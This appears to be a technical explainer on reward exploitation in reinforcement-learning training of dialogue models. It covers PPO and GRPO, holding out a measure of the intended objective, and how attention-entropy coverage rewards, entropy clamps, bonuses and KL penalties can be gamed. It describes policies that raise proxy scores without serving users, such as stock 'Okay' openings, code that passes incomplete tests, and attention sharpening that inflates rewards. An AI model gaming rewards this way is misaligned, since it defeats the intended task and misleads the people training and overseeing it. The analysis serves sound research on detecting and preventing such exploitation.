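# Proxy reward exploitation in dialogue training and the use of entropy to prevent it

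## Proxy rewards, attention and entropy in dialogue training

Developers often use reinforcement learning in the last stage of training a conversational language model. The model writes replies, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number, and training adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score is a proxy for the quality of the conversation, which no program can measure directly. Reward exploitation, often called reward hacking in the literature, occurs when the score rises but the conversation doesn't improve or gets worse. Several proposed remedies use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Others limit how far training can move the model from its starting point.

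In one counselling conversation, the counsellor asks a user what made them smile that day. The user answers that it was their wife, whom they met for ice cream after her dentist's appointment. A language model then writes the counsellor's next reply. It calls the story "a really lovely image" and asks, "What was she like on that first date?", although the story didn't include a first date. Finally, it offers to change the subject to family or anything else on the user's mind.

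*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) prints this reply without an individual score, but reports average scores for the model that wrote it. Over 200 training steps, the model's average score kept rising on the reward model, a second model that predicts which replies a clinical psychologist would prefer. Its score on MindEval, an outside benchmark that rates counselling conversations from 1 to 6, peaked early at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. MindEval is also a proxy, since one language model plays the patient and another rates the conversation. Ratings of the same conversations by two other models also peaked early and then declined.

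### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A policy is a probability distribution over possible replies, given the conversation so far. The model samples a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Because sampling is random, the same conversation can yield different replies. Training depends on this variation because a reward can favour one reply over another only if the policy sometimes produces both.

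The reward can come from several sources. Baldo and colleagues used a preference reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The 
probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is modeled as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, so the chance is even when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, had a language model compare each reply with what a real person had said at that point in the conversation. The reward can also come from user ratings, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated with a language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

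A score of 6 is good only if the policy usually scores lower. Common training methods therefore adjust a reply's probability according to its advantage, which is the reply's reward minus an estimate of the usual reward.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets that estimate from a critic, an extra network that learns to predict the reward from the conversation so far. PPO also restrains each update by clipping the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, clipping removes any gain in the training objective from moving this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. If the band is 20% either way and a token with a positive advantage starts at probability 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 in that update does not improve the objective further.

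Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits the critic, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as often as large as the policy. GRPO draws a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their mean reward in place of the critic's estimate. For example, four replies with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3, so their advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Baldo and colleagues leave that step out. Both Baldo and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues drew sixteen replies per prompt. Because GRPO compares replies only within their group, when all sixteen share a bad habit, no reply gains an advantage by avoiding it.

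Everything so far concerns one reply to a fixed conversation. In multi-turn training the reply joins the history, a real or simulated user answers, and the policy writes again with the whole exchange as its input. Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity (2025), in *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement*, reward every turn separately and add the rewards up, with an adjustable weight λ for each turn:

R_dialogue = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + … + λ_T R_T

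They train with PPO, and the advantage of a reply counts the rewards from its own turn onwards. Suppose three turns have equal weights and rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The middle reply earned no reward on its own turn but gets credit for 2. That credit can be deserved, as when a good question draws out an answer that makes the next turn easy, but a useless reply would get the same credit. Baldo and colleagues used a coarser rule in their own multi-turn runs, averaging the scores of up to four replies and applying a single advantage to every token in those replies.

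Multi-turn training also puts the policy's earlier replies in its context, so a stock phrase from the opening turn is part of the input for every later reply. Baldo and colleagues thought this might help, because the reward model's input would also contain the repetition and its score might drop, but exploitation still occurred in their run.

### Telling exploitation from noise

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The intended objective is what the designers want, which here is a conversation that serves the user. Reward exploitation means raising the proxy reward without serving the intended objective, or at its expense. To test for it, a researcher needs a measure of the intended objective that is not used in training.

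Programming tasks make it easy to distinguish reward hacking from ordinary failure. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded a model for passing an incomplete set of software tests and withheld the complete set. In their diagnostic set, a program counts as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. A program that scores below 0.8 on the incomplete tests is an ordinary failure because it does not earn the reward. Programs with a high proxy score and a middling true score form a separate category. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing definition of a hack, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

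No complete test set exists for conversation, so researchers hold out a weaker measure from training. Baldo and colleagues held out MindEval. Gandhi and colleagues measured the probability that their policy assigned to real people's replies. For a policy that reasoned before answering, the mean log-probability of those replies fell from −3.56 to −10.2 during training, while the judge's score rose throughout. Gandhi and colleagues wanted the policy to predict people, and this is strong evidence that it got worse at doing so. The same drop would be weaker evidence that an assistant had got worse, because a helpful reply need not resemble what an ordinary person would have said.

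Every learned reward makes mistakes, so a high score on a bad reply is not enough to establish exploitation. The counselling reward model of Baldo and colleagues agreed with the recorded preference on 78.5% of held-out pairs, which means it misranked roughly one in five. If those mistakes were random, similar bad replies would win in some groups and lose in others, and the errors would largely cancel over many updates. Training would be slower and less reliable, but it would not consistently favour any particular kind of bad reply.

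Mistakes that share a cause, however, add up over training. Suppose a reward model adds a fifth of a point to any reply that opens with "Okay". The effect is too small to notice in a single comparison, but it favours the same kind of reply every time, and Baldo and colleagues trained on 6,400 groups of replies over 200 steps. In their counselling run, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. An accuracy figure does not reveal this kind of error because it is based only on the number of wrongly ranked pairs, not on what they have in common.

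The "Okay" case also shows the limits of judging replies one at a time. As Baldo and colleagues point out, opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless, but opening most replies with it is a problem. The evidence therefore has to come from the policy's behaviour across many replies and over the course of training. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the intended objective falls. In the coding experiment of Beigi and colleagues, the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86 while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12, a widening gap that random scoring errors would not produce.

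*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarises a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. These expected values are averages over everything a policy does. The condition is very strict, because it fails if there is even one way to raise the proxy's average that lowers the true reward's average.

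### Attention and the two entropies

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To write each token, a transformer computes a set of attention weights over the tokens it reads and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so more weight on "dentist" means less on the other tokens. A transformer has successive layers, each with parallel units called heads, and each head computes its own set of weights. Kiruluta and colleagues average over the heads and the last few layers to get one weight per token.

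Attention weights require no human labour, and several groups have built rewards from them. A coverage reward scores the share of attention that a reply's tokens give to tokens the designers marked as important. *A Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) applied one to single replies, and Kiruluta and colleagues extended it to whole dialogue histories. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) uses GRPO with a different form of attention-based reward to train a system that simulates patients with substance use disorder. Kiruluta and colleagues also include a focus term that favours concentrated attention, which requires a measure of concentration.

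Shannon entropy supplies it. For probabilities or weights p₁, p₂, … that sum to one,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take four tokens, "wife", "dentist", "ice" and "cream". If "dentist" has all the weight, the sum is −(1 × ln 1) = 0. If each token has a quarter, it is −4 × (0.25 × ln 0.25) = ln 4, or 1.386 nats, the most that four tokens allow. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94. The maximum grows with the number of tokens: for a history of 1,000 tokens it is 6.9 nats, so a value of 1.386, which means perfectly even attention over four tokens, would there mean attention of a highly concentrated kind. This matters in multi-turn training, where the history gets longer with every turn.

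The literature applies this formula to two different things. Attention entropy measures how widely the model's attention spreads over the tokens it reads at one step of writing. The focus term is the negative of the average attention entropy over the reply. Policy entropy measures how random the model's choice of the next word or the whole reply is. When a paper on dialogue training reports that "entropy" fell, the reader has to check which one fell, because neither determines the other.

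A minimum on attention entropy does not set a minimum on the variety of replies. If all the attention rests on "dentist" while the policy gives equal probability to four possible next words, attention entropy is 0 and policy entropy is 1.386 nats. If attention spreads evenly over the four input tokens while the policy writes "Okay" with certainty, attention entropy is 1.386 nats and policy entropy is 0. In a real model, the next word depends on what attention passes along, so training that changes one entropy will usually change the other, but the second can rise or fall.

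### Clamps, floors, bonuses and penalties

A reward can include entropy through a clamp or a floor, which sound similar but act differently. An entropy clamp replaces any value below a set minimum with that minimum when the reward is computed. Kiruluta and colleagues propose a clamp on attention entropy to stop attention from collapsing onto the earliest part of a long history. An entropy floor enforces the minimum, either with a penalty that grows as entropy falls further below it or with a hard constraint that rules out lower values. The table shows a focus term under each device, with a minimum of 0.5 nats and, for the floor, an illustrative penalty of 2 per nat of shortfall.

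| Attention entropy (nats) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus term alone | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Focus term with a clamp | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Focus term with a floor | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Without the clamp or the floor, the reward keeps improving as attention narrows. The clamp removes the gain from narrowing below an entropy of 0.5 but doesn't push entropy back up, so entropy can keep falling without penalty if another part of the reward favours narrow attention. With the floor, the reward gets worse as entropy falls below 0.5, and 0.5 is the best value in the table. If the floor's penalty were less than 1 per nat, the focus term would outweigh it and narrowing would still improve the reward.

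An entropy bonus adds a fixed multiple of policy entropy to the reward. It has no threshold, so it encourages randomness even in a policy that already has plenty. With a multiple of 0.1, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 nats adds 0.01 to the reward, and so does a rise from 1.2 to 1.3.

"Penalty" is the general word for anything that a designer subtracts from the reward, and in this field the most common one uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It measures how far a distribution π has moved from another, π_ref:

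KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum, over all outcomes, of π × ln(π / π_ref)

Here π is the trained policy and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. The divergence is zero when their distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its replies with "Okay" and the trained policy opens 60% that way. Considering only whether a reply has that opening, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.99), or about 2.09 nats. The divergence over whole replies is at least this large. Swapping the two policies in this calculation gives about 0.86 nats, because the divergence is not symmetric.

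A KL penalty subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from what training maximises. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes it directly in the GRPO objective. PPO's clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, so many small updates can still add up to a large drift. The KL penalty instead uses a fixed reference policy and grows as the policy drifts from it. Like an entropy bonus, it changes which policy is optimal, in addition to any effect on the path training takes.

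How much the divergence penalty restrains the policy depends on β. Gandhi and colleagues describe their β as low, but give it as 0.001 in the main text and 0.01 in the table of settings. Even at 0.01, the jump from 1% to 60% would add a penalty of only about 0.02, while the judge reward ranges from 0 to 2. A larger β would penalise the habit more, but the divergence measures only distance from the reference, so a policy that had moved equally far towards better counselling would receive the same penalty.

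## What an attention-based coverage reward pays for

The formula of a coverage reward is short enough to check by hand, which makes it a useful first case of reward exploitation. Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity published their version, cross-attention-guided self-reinforcement (CAGSR), for single replies in April 2025 and for whole dialogues in June 2025. They assume that when a model writes a relevant reply, its attention falls selectively on the informative words of the prompt, so training should favour replies written with that kind of attention.

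"Entropy" in this section always means attention entropy. The randomness of the policy's word choice does not enter the CAGSR reward.

### The formula

The models in both papers have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the reply. Cross-attention is the step at which the decoder reads the input. A(s, j) is the cross-attention weight on input token j when the model generates reply token s.

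The designers first choose a set of important input tokens by a fixed rule. The set might contain names, keywords, or words with a high inverse document frequency, meaning words that occur in few documents. If n is the number of important tokens and |y| the number of tokens in the reply, the reward is

coverage = (1 / (|y| × n)) × the sum of A(s, j) over every reply token s and every important token j

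focus = −(1 / |y|) × the sum over s of H(A(s))

R = α × coverage + β × focus − γ × repetition

where H(A(s)) is the entropy of the attention weights at step s. In *A Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, which covers single replies, the repetition term counts runs of words that occur more than once in the reply. A preliminary grid search set α to 1.0, β to 0.5 and γ to 1.0.

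The dialogue version applies the same coverage and focus terms to the whole history, including the model's own earlier replies. Kiruluta and colleagues also change the repetition term, which now measures the fraction of the reply's word sequences that already appear in the history. As a side effect, the term does not penalize a reply that repeats itself, as long as the repeated phrase is new to the conversation. It also penalizes a counsellor's reply for mentioning "ice cream" after the user has, although the coverage term rewards attention to those same words.

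Both papers anticipate exploitation of the reward. The single-reply paper warns of "artificially spiky attention patterns" that raise coverage or focus without improving the reply. To prevent this, it suggests a lower bound on entropy, checks for repetitive text and a small amount of human-labelled data.

For dialogues, Kiruluta and colleagues expect a different problem, in which attention settles on the earliest turns. The coverage formula has no term for a token's age, so attention to an important word in the first message earns as much as attention to one in the latest message. The first message is also part of every later history, so a single habit of reading it would work at every turn. Their remedy is an entropy clamp whose minimum rises with the turn number t:

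d_t = d_0 + k(t − 1)

The clamp applies at every generation step. They argue that it stops attention from collapsing onto one token and shifts some of it to newer tokens. They treat d_0 and k as tunable settings and give no values.

### Ten tokens, four of them important

The coverage term first sums attention over the important tokens, so despite its name, it doesn't measure how widely attention is spread among them. If important tokens receive 100% of the attention, coverage is 1/n whether one token gets all of it or each gets an equal share.

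Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, four of them important, and the reply contains no repetition. The table shows the scores the formula gives to four invented attention patterns, each held constant through the reply, using the published weights of 1.0 for coverage and 0.5 for focus. None of these scores were measured in a training run.

| Where the attention goes | Coverage | Entropy (nats) | Reward | With a clamp at 1.0 | With the clamp and a penalty |
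|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one important token | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Evenly on the four important tokens | 0.25 | 1.386 | −0.443 | −0.443 | −0.443 |
| 60% evenly on the four, 40% evenly on the other six | 0.15 | 2.221 | −0.961 | −0.961 | −0.961 |
| All on one unimportant token | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Under the original reward, attention fixed on a single important token gets the highest score. Attention spread evenly over all four important tokens has the same coverage, but the focus term lowers its score by 0.5 × 1.386 = 0.693. The broadest pattern, perhaps the closest to ordinary reading, scores below both.

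The last row shows a more serious problem. Attention fixed on one unimportant token, such as a comma, scores 0, which is higher than the score for attention spread evenly over all the important words. This happens because the focus term can vary much more than the coverage term. With ten tokens, coverage can vary by at most 0.25, while the weighted focus term can vary by 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15. The imbalance grows with the length of the input. For a history of 300 tokens, 120 of them important, coverage can vary by 1/120, or about 0.008, and the weighted focus term by 2.85. With these weights, almost all the reward a policy could gain by changing its attention comes from narrowing it rather than from directing it to important tokens.

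Researchers disagree about whether narrow attention is a good sign. *SpatialReward* (2026), a study of reward models for image editing, treats low attention entropy as a symptom of failure. Its baseline model concentrated its attention on sink tokens, which absorb attention without supplying much information. *ChronoVision* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards low entropy when training a model to put video frames in order. Both groups say they are preventing "attention collapse". *ChronoVision* also rewards the exactly correct order, whereas CAGSR has no correct answer to counterbalance its focus term. Removing the focus reward from *ChronoVision* lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

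Averaging over steps also hides whether attention moves between tokens. Suppose a four-token reply is written with all the attention on a different important token at each step. This could be an excellent reading of the prompt, since each word of the reply draws on the relevant word. But coverage is 0.25 and entropy is 0 at every step, so the reply scores 0.25, the same as one written with the attention stuck on a single token throughout. A minimum on the entropy of each step would not distinguish the two replies either.

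### What the clamp changes

A clamp at 1.0 nats changes the focus term for the stuck pattern to −0.5 × 1.0, which lowers its reward from 0.25 to −0.25. That is still the highest reward in its column, because the clamp removes only the 0.5 that the policy could gain by narrowing its attention from 1.0 nats to 0.

A pattern that gives 67% of the attention to one important token and 11% to each of the other three has an entropy of about 1.0 nats, so under the clamp it scores −0.25, the same as the stuck pattern. Every pattern confined to the important tokens with an entropy between 0 and 1.0 nats gets this score. A policy whose attention has already collapsed therefore gains nothing by spreading it a little, and it loses reward if it raises the entropy above 1.0 nats.

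The last column of the table keeps the clamp and adds a floor, with a penalty of 1 for every nat below the minimum. The stuck pattern is one nat below the minimum, so its score drops to −1.25, lower than both of the broader patterns that attend to the important tokens. Any penalty above 0.193 per nat would put it below attention spread evenly over the four tokens. Without the clamp, the focus term would offset part of the penalty, and the stuck pattern would score −0.75 with the same penalty of 1 per nat.

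The best attainable score under the clamp and penalty is −0.25, which the policy reaches by keeping all its attention on important tokens at an entropy of exactly 1.0 nats. The 67% pattern achieves this, as do some patterns that ignore one of the four important tokens, because attention spread over three tokens can have an entropy of up to 1.099 nats. The penalty prevents attention from collapsing onto one or two tokens, but the minimum entropy the designers chose now determines how widely attention spreads, regardless of what the conversation requires.

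Kiruluta and colleagues may have meant the clamp to act on the model's attention rather than on the reward calculation. They say that it forces the model to distribute its attention, and they use "clamp" and "floor" for the same device. But replacing a computed entropy with a larger number does not change the attention weights that produced it. To guarantee a minimum entropy, the system would have to change the weights while the model writes, and the paper does not specify how. The abstract adds to the uncertainty because it describes a penalty on low-entropy focus, whereas the formula rewards low entropy.

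One way to alter the weights would be to blend them with a uniform distribution until the entropy reaches the minimum. In the ten-token case, a pattern stuck on one important token would reach 1.0 nats with about 78% of the attention still on that token and 2.4% on each of the other nine. Its reward would be about −0.286, which is still higher than the reward for attending evenly to the important tokens. The blend would prevent total collapse, but it would spread the released attention equally across all tokens, whether they are commas or names.

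The ablation is compatible with either reading. Removing the clamp lowered the measure of whether replies stay on topic by 2%. The clamp could produce that difference just by removing the incentive to narrow attention further, without rewarding broader attention.

The method in *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) does push entropy up. *TQL* trains value networks, which predict the future reward of an action, on simulated control tasks. The loss includes a term −αH for each layer, where H is the entropy of the attention weights. During training, α grows while entropy is below a target, which increases the pressure to spread attention, and shrinks once entropy exceeds the target. Because the term is in the loss, its gradient acts directly on the parameters that produce the attention weights. In one comparison without this control, enlarging the network cut the success rate from 46% to 6%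 as attention collapsed. The networks did not write dialogue and their reward was not based on attention, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show that it would improve a conversation.

### Old tokens, long conversations and bland replies

Even an entropy floor with a working penalty doesn't control which tokens receive attention, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the attention weights. Swapping the weights of an old token and a new one leaves the entropy unchanged. Equal attention to four words from the user's first message gives 1.386 nats, as does equal attention to four words from the latest message, so both satisfy a minimum of 1.0.

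Raising the minimum at each turn does not solve this quickly. Suppose d_0 = 1, k = 0.5, and each turn adds 100 tokens to the history. Attention over the first 100 tokens alone can reach an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The minimum is 4.5 nats at turn 8 and 5 at turn 9. A policy could therefore meet the minimum through turn 8 while attending only to the opening turn, which is the fixation the clamp was supposed to prevent.

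In longer conversations the rising minimum creates the opposite problem. It grows by the same amount every turn, but the largest possible entropy grows only with the logarithm of the history's length. These are the two quantities for the same settings:

| Turn | Tokens in the history | Minimum entropy (nats) | Largest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 2.0 | 5.70 |
| 8 | 800 | 4.5 | 6.68 |
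| 13 | 1,300 | 7.0 | 7.17 |
| 14 | 1,400 | 7.5 | 7.24 |

At turn 13, attention can still reach the minimum, but only if it is nearly uniform. An entropy of 7.0 nats corresponds to an even spread over about 1,100 of the 1,300 tokens, including punctuation. From turn 14, no attention pattern can reach the minimum. A clamp then replaces every entropy with d_t, so the focus term is the same for all replies and no longer affects which one scores best. A penalty would apply to every reply and push attention towards a uniform spread, and a hard constraint would have no solution.

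Kiruluta and colleagues propose keeping only about the last 1,024 tokens of long histories and summarising the rest. This would move the crossing one turn earlier, to turn 13, since ln 1,024 is 6.93. Their experiments could not reveal the problem at settings like these because they trained on three-turn conversations with at most 64 tokens per reply.

A minimum set as a fraction of the largest possible entropy would avoid the crossing. Shen and colleagues divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of visual tokens, which keeps their focus reward between 0 and 1 for an input of any size. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also uses normalised attention entropy, to select which reply tokens to train on. With a fraction of one half, attention would have to be as spread out as if it were divided evenly among a number of tokens equal to the square root of the history's length, or about 17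 tokens out of 300 and 37 out of 1,400. This minimum could be met for a history of any length, but it would still not depend on which tokens the policy reads.

Dividing by n, the number of important tokens in the history, can also penalize informative replies. Each reply becomes part of the next history, so a reply that adds important tokens raises n for later turns. The division is harmless within a single turn, because all candidate replies to the same history share the same n. Suppose the history contains four important tokens, and the policy can either write "Okay, tell me more" or give an answer that adds four more, such as names and rare words. If 80% of the attention on the next turn goes to important tokens in both cases, coverage is 0.8/4 = 0.2 after the bland reply and 0.8/8 = 0.1 after the informative one.

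The CAGSR advantage for a reply includes the rewards from later turns, so the bland reply gets credit for the higher coverage. A good question that draws a detailed answer from the user gets less credit, because the user's new details also increase n. The effect is modest, since a coverage difference of 0.1 changes the reward as much as a difference of 0.2 nats in average entropy, but it consistently favours conversations with less content. Longer histories also let attention spread more widely, which lowers the focus term.

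The memory-saving steps could add a related loophole. For histories longer than roughly 1,000 tokens, Kiruluta and colleagues discard tokens that have low inverse document frequency or receive almost no attention. They do not say whether an important token discarded for lack of attention is still counted in n. If not, ignoring important tokens raises the score. For example, if three of four important tokens were ignored and discarded, attending to the remaining one would give a coverage of 1 instead of 0.25.

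### A reward that changes with the policy

The CAGSR reward comes from the policy's own attention weights, so each update to the policy can change the score of a reply even when its wording stays the same. A preference reward model, by contrast, usually stays fixed while the policy trains.

Write R_θ(x, y) for the reward of reply y to input x when the policy has parameters θ. Training maximises the average of this reward over the policy's replies, and the exact gradient of that average has two parts:

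gradient = average of [R_θ(x, y) × ∇ ln π_θ(y | x)] + average of [∇ R_θ(x, y)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The first part makes high-scoring replies more likely. The second changes the parameters so that the same replies get higher scores. *A Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* writes out only the first part, which treats the reward as a number from outside the model. Under that rule, no update directly optimizes for sharper attention. Attention can still shift, because the same parameters affect both attention and word choice, and because some wordings go with narrower attention than others. With the second part included, training could raise the reward by sharpening attention even if the policy kept writing the same replies.

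Attention can change without affecting the text. For example, if two tokens supply identical information to a head, shifting its attention from a 50–50 split to 100% on one of them leaves the head's output unchanged. But entropy falls from 0.693 nats to 0, and the reward rises by up to 0.35 at the published weight. Real tokens rarely supply identical information, but when the information is similar, the output changes little.

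A KL penalty would not reliably detect this, because two models can give every reply the same probability while distributing attention differently. Neither paper includes a KL penalty in the CAGSR training objective.

The choice of which attention to measure can also create a mismatch between the score and the policy's attention as a whole. In their dialogue experiments, Kiruluta and colleagues scored only the final decoder layer, so the policy could gather information broadly in earlier layers and attend narrowly in the last one. They also averaged over heads before computing entropy. If four heads each fix on a different token, the average is an even spread over four tokens with an entropy of 1.386 nats, and a floor on the averaged entropy would not detect that every head has collapsed.

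For these reasons, a rising reward curve is weak evidence that replies have improved or even changed. To check whether the measurement has changed, a developer could save some replies from the start of training and rescore them later with the current policy's attention. If their scores rise too, part of the apparent progress comes from the change in measurement.

*Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) trains attention in a way that avoids this circularity. The method uses a separate reward to compute an advantage for each whole reply. If the advantage is positive, an extra loss term keeps the policy's attention close to the pattern it had when it generated that reply. If the advantage is negative, the term pushes attention away from that pattern. Sharper attention is therefore reinforced only when it accompanies replies that score well on the separate reward, though that reward may still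 be exploitable, like any other proxy.

### Repairing the coverage term

The formula suggests several repairs. Except where a source is named, they follow from the mathematics above and do not come from training experiments.

To reward breadth, the designers could average the attention to each important token over the whole reply, then combine those averages with a function that falls when any of them is low, such as the minimum or the geometric mean. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n averages. It equals the ordinary mean when all the tokens get the same attention and is lower otherwise. The next table compares the minimum and the geometric mean with the original coverage, before any focus term.

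| Attention to the four important tokens | Original coverage | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one throughout the reply | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| All on one at a time, each for a quarter of the reply | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Evenly on all four at every step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 67% on one, 11% on each of the others | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Both repairs, the minimum and the geometric mean, distinguish attention that is stuck on one token from attention that moves among all four. The original coverage and a per-step entropy floor do not. The minimum depends only on the token that has received the least attention, so more attention to the other tokens does not raise the reward. The geometric mean rises with more attention to any token, once every token has received some.

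Neither repair works if the focus term is unchanged. With the geometric mean in place of coverage, the stuck pattern scores 0 and evenly spread attention at every step scores 0.25 − 0.693 = −0.443. To reverse that order, the designers would have to reduce β below about 0.18 or keep the clamp. With a clamp at 1.0, the stuck pattern falls to −0.5, slightly below the score for evenly spread attention.

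The repairs also depend more on the list of important tokens being accurate. A misspelt word is rare, so a rule based on document frequency may mark it as important, and a reply that sensibly ignores it would then score 0 on either measure. Adding a small constant to each token's average before taking the geometric mean makes this penalty less severe. With a constant of 0.01, the stuck pattern scores about 0.03 instead of 0.

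*Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* includes a published relative of this idea. Its simulated patient should express a given psychological trait, such as a belief or coping strategy, while answering the counsellor's question. The prompt has a section for each. If f and q are the shares of attention on the trait section and the question section, the main part of the reward is

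0.6f + 0.4q + 0.6 × f^0.6 × q^0.4

and a further bonus favours dense attention to either section. With all the attention on the trait, the expression gives 0.6. With 60% on the trait and 40% on the question, the first two terms give only 0.52, but the weighted geometric mean adds 0.31, for a total of 0.83. Without that last term the one-sided pattern would win. The protection applies between sections only. Inside each section the formula adds up attention as CAGSR does, so one token from the trait and one from the question would be enough.

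To address the problem of old turns, the designers could calculate coverage separately for each turn. Adding the results would recreate the original weakness in a new form, because the policy could get the most reward by concentrating on the turn with the fewest important tokens. Taking the minimum over turns would prevent that, but the policy would then have to attend to every earlier subject, even after the user has moved on from the ice cream to a problem at work. A separate requirement for the latest user message is more modest. It targets the failure that Kiruluta and colleagues describe and leaves the policy free to use earlier turns when they matter.

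The reward's dependence on the policy's own weights needs a different fix. After the policy writes a reply, the system could run the text through a frozen copy of the original model and measure the attention there. The same words would then get the same score throughout training, and sharpening the policy's attention would raise the score only if it also changed the reply. The extra run takes more computation, but a system with a KL penalty already runs a reference policy over each reply and could collect the attention weights from that run.

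The drawback is that the score no longer measures the trained policy's attention to the conversation. It measures the frozen copy's attention when the copy is made to produce the same words, including words it would have been unlikely to generate. The frozen copy is in effect another fixed reward model, and the policy can still learn to produce text that scores well on it. Copied text is an obvious candidate, because a model reproducing a passage is likely to attend to that passage, and the simulated-patient policies did copy the prompt when the reward covered only one of its sections. CAGSR's penalty for reusing words from the history would discourage copying, but it would also discourage replies that repeat the user's words for a good reason.

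## What entropy bonuses and KL penalties do to the best policy in theory

A repaired attention reward is still a proxy, as is a preference model or a judge. Developers therefore often add a second term, either an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, that does not depend on how the reward was built. In a simple setting, an exact formula describes how either term changes the best policy.

"Entropy" in this section always means policy entropy, measured over whole replies.

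The best policy maximises the average proxy reward plus the added term. The formulas below assume one reply to a fixed conversation, a finite list of possible replies, and a policy that can give those replies any probabilities. A real training run may stop well short of the best policy, so the formulas show the direction of training but are little help in predicting where a short run will end.

### The two formulas

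With an entropy bonus of weight a, training maximises the average of r(y) − a ln π(y) over the policy's replies, where r(y) is the proxy reward of reply y. The best policy is

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/a) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(r(y)/a) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange: r(y) = a ln π*(y) + a ln Z. Substituting this for the reward gives

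average reward + a × entropy = a ln Z − a × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) starts its analysis of language models from this formula.

The same steps work for a KL penalty with coefficient b (the β of the earlier formulas). Each reply now contributes r(y) − b ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and the best policy is

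π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

with Z now the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/b).

The two formulas differ only in the reference probability. If there are N possible replies and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/N, then KL(π ‖ π_ref) = ln N − H, where H is the policy's entropy. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, plus a constant that doesn't change which policy is best. The usual reference policy is a trained language model, which makes sensible sentences far more likely than random strings, while the uniform distribution makes them equally likely.

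Under an entropy bonus, the best policy's odds of giving reply A over reply B are exp((r_A − r_B)/a), so the reply with the higher proxy reward is always more likely, even if it exploits the proxy. Changing the coefficient a makes this preference stronger or weaker but never reverses it. A KL penalty multiplies these odds by the reference policy's odds, which can make the reply with the lower proxy reward more likely.

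### One honest reply, one exploit and a thousand junk strings

Suppose the policy can write an honest reply with a proxy reward of 2, an exploit with a reward of 3, or any of 1,000 junk strings, each with a reward of 0. Only the honest reply serves the user. With an entropy bonus, the best policy divides its probability as follows.

| Weight of the bonus (a) | Honest | Exploit | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
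| 1 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 27.7% | 68.6% |
| 0.4 | 5.0% | 61.2% | 33.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.03% |

The honest reply's probability peaks at about 5%, when a ≈ 0.395, and the exploit is then 12.6 times as likely. A larger bonus spreads probability over the many junk replies. A smaller one removes the junk but leaves the exploit exp(1/a) times as likely as the honest reply, a ratio that grows as a shrinks.

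An assumption of a thousand junk strings is far too low. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are junk. With even a million junk strings, the honest reply's best share falls to about 0.5%.

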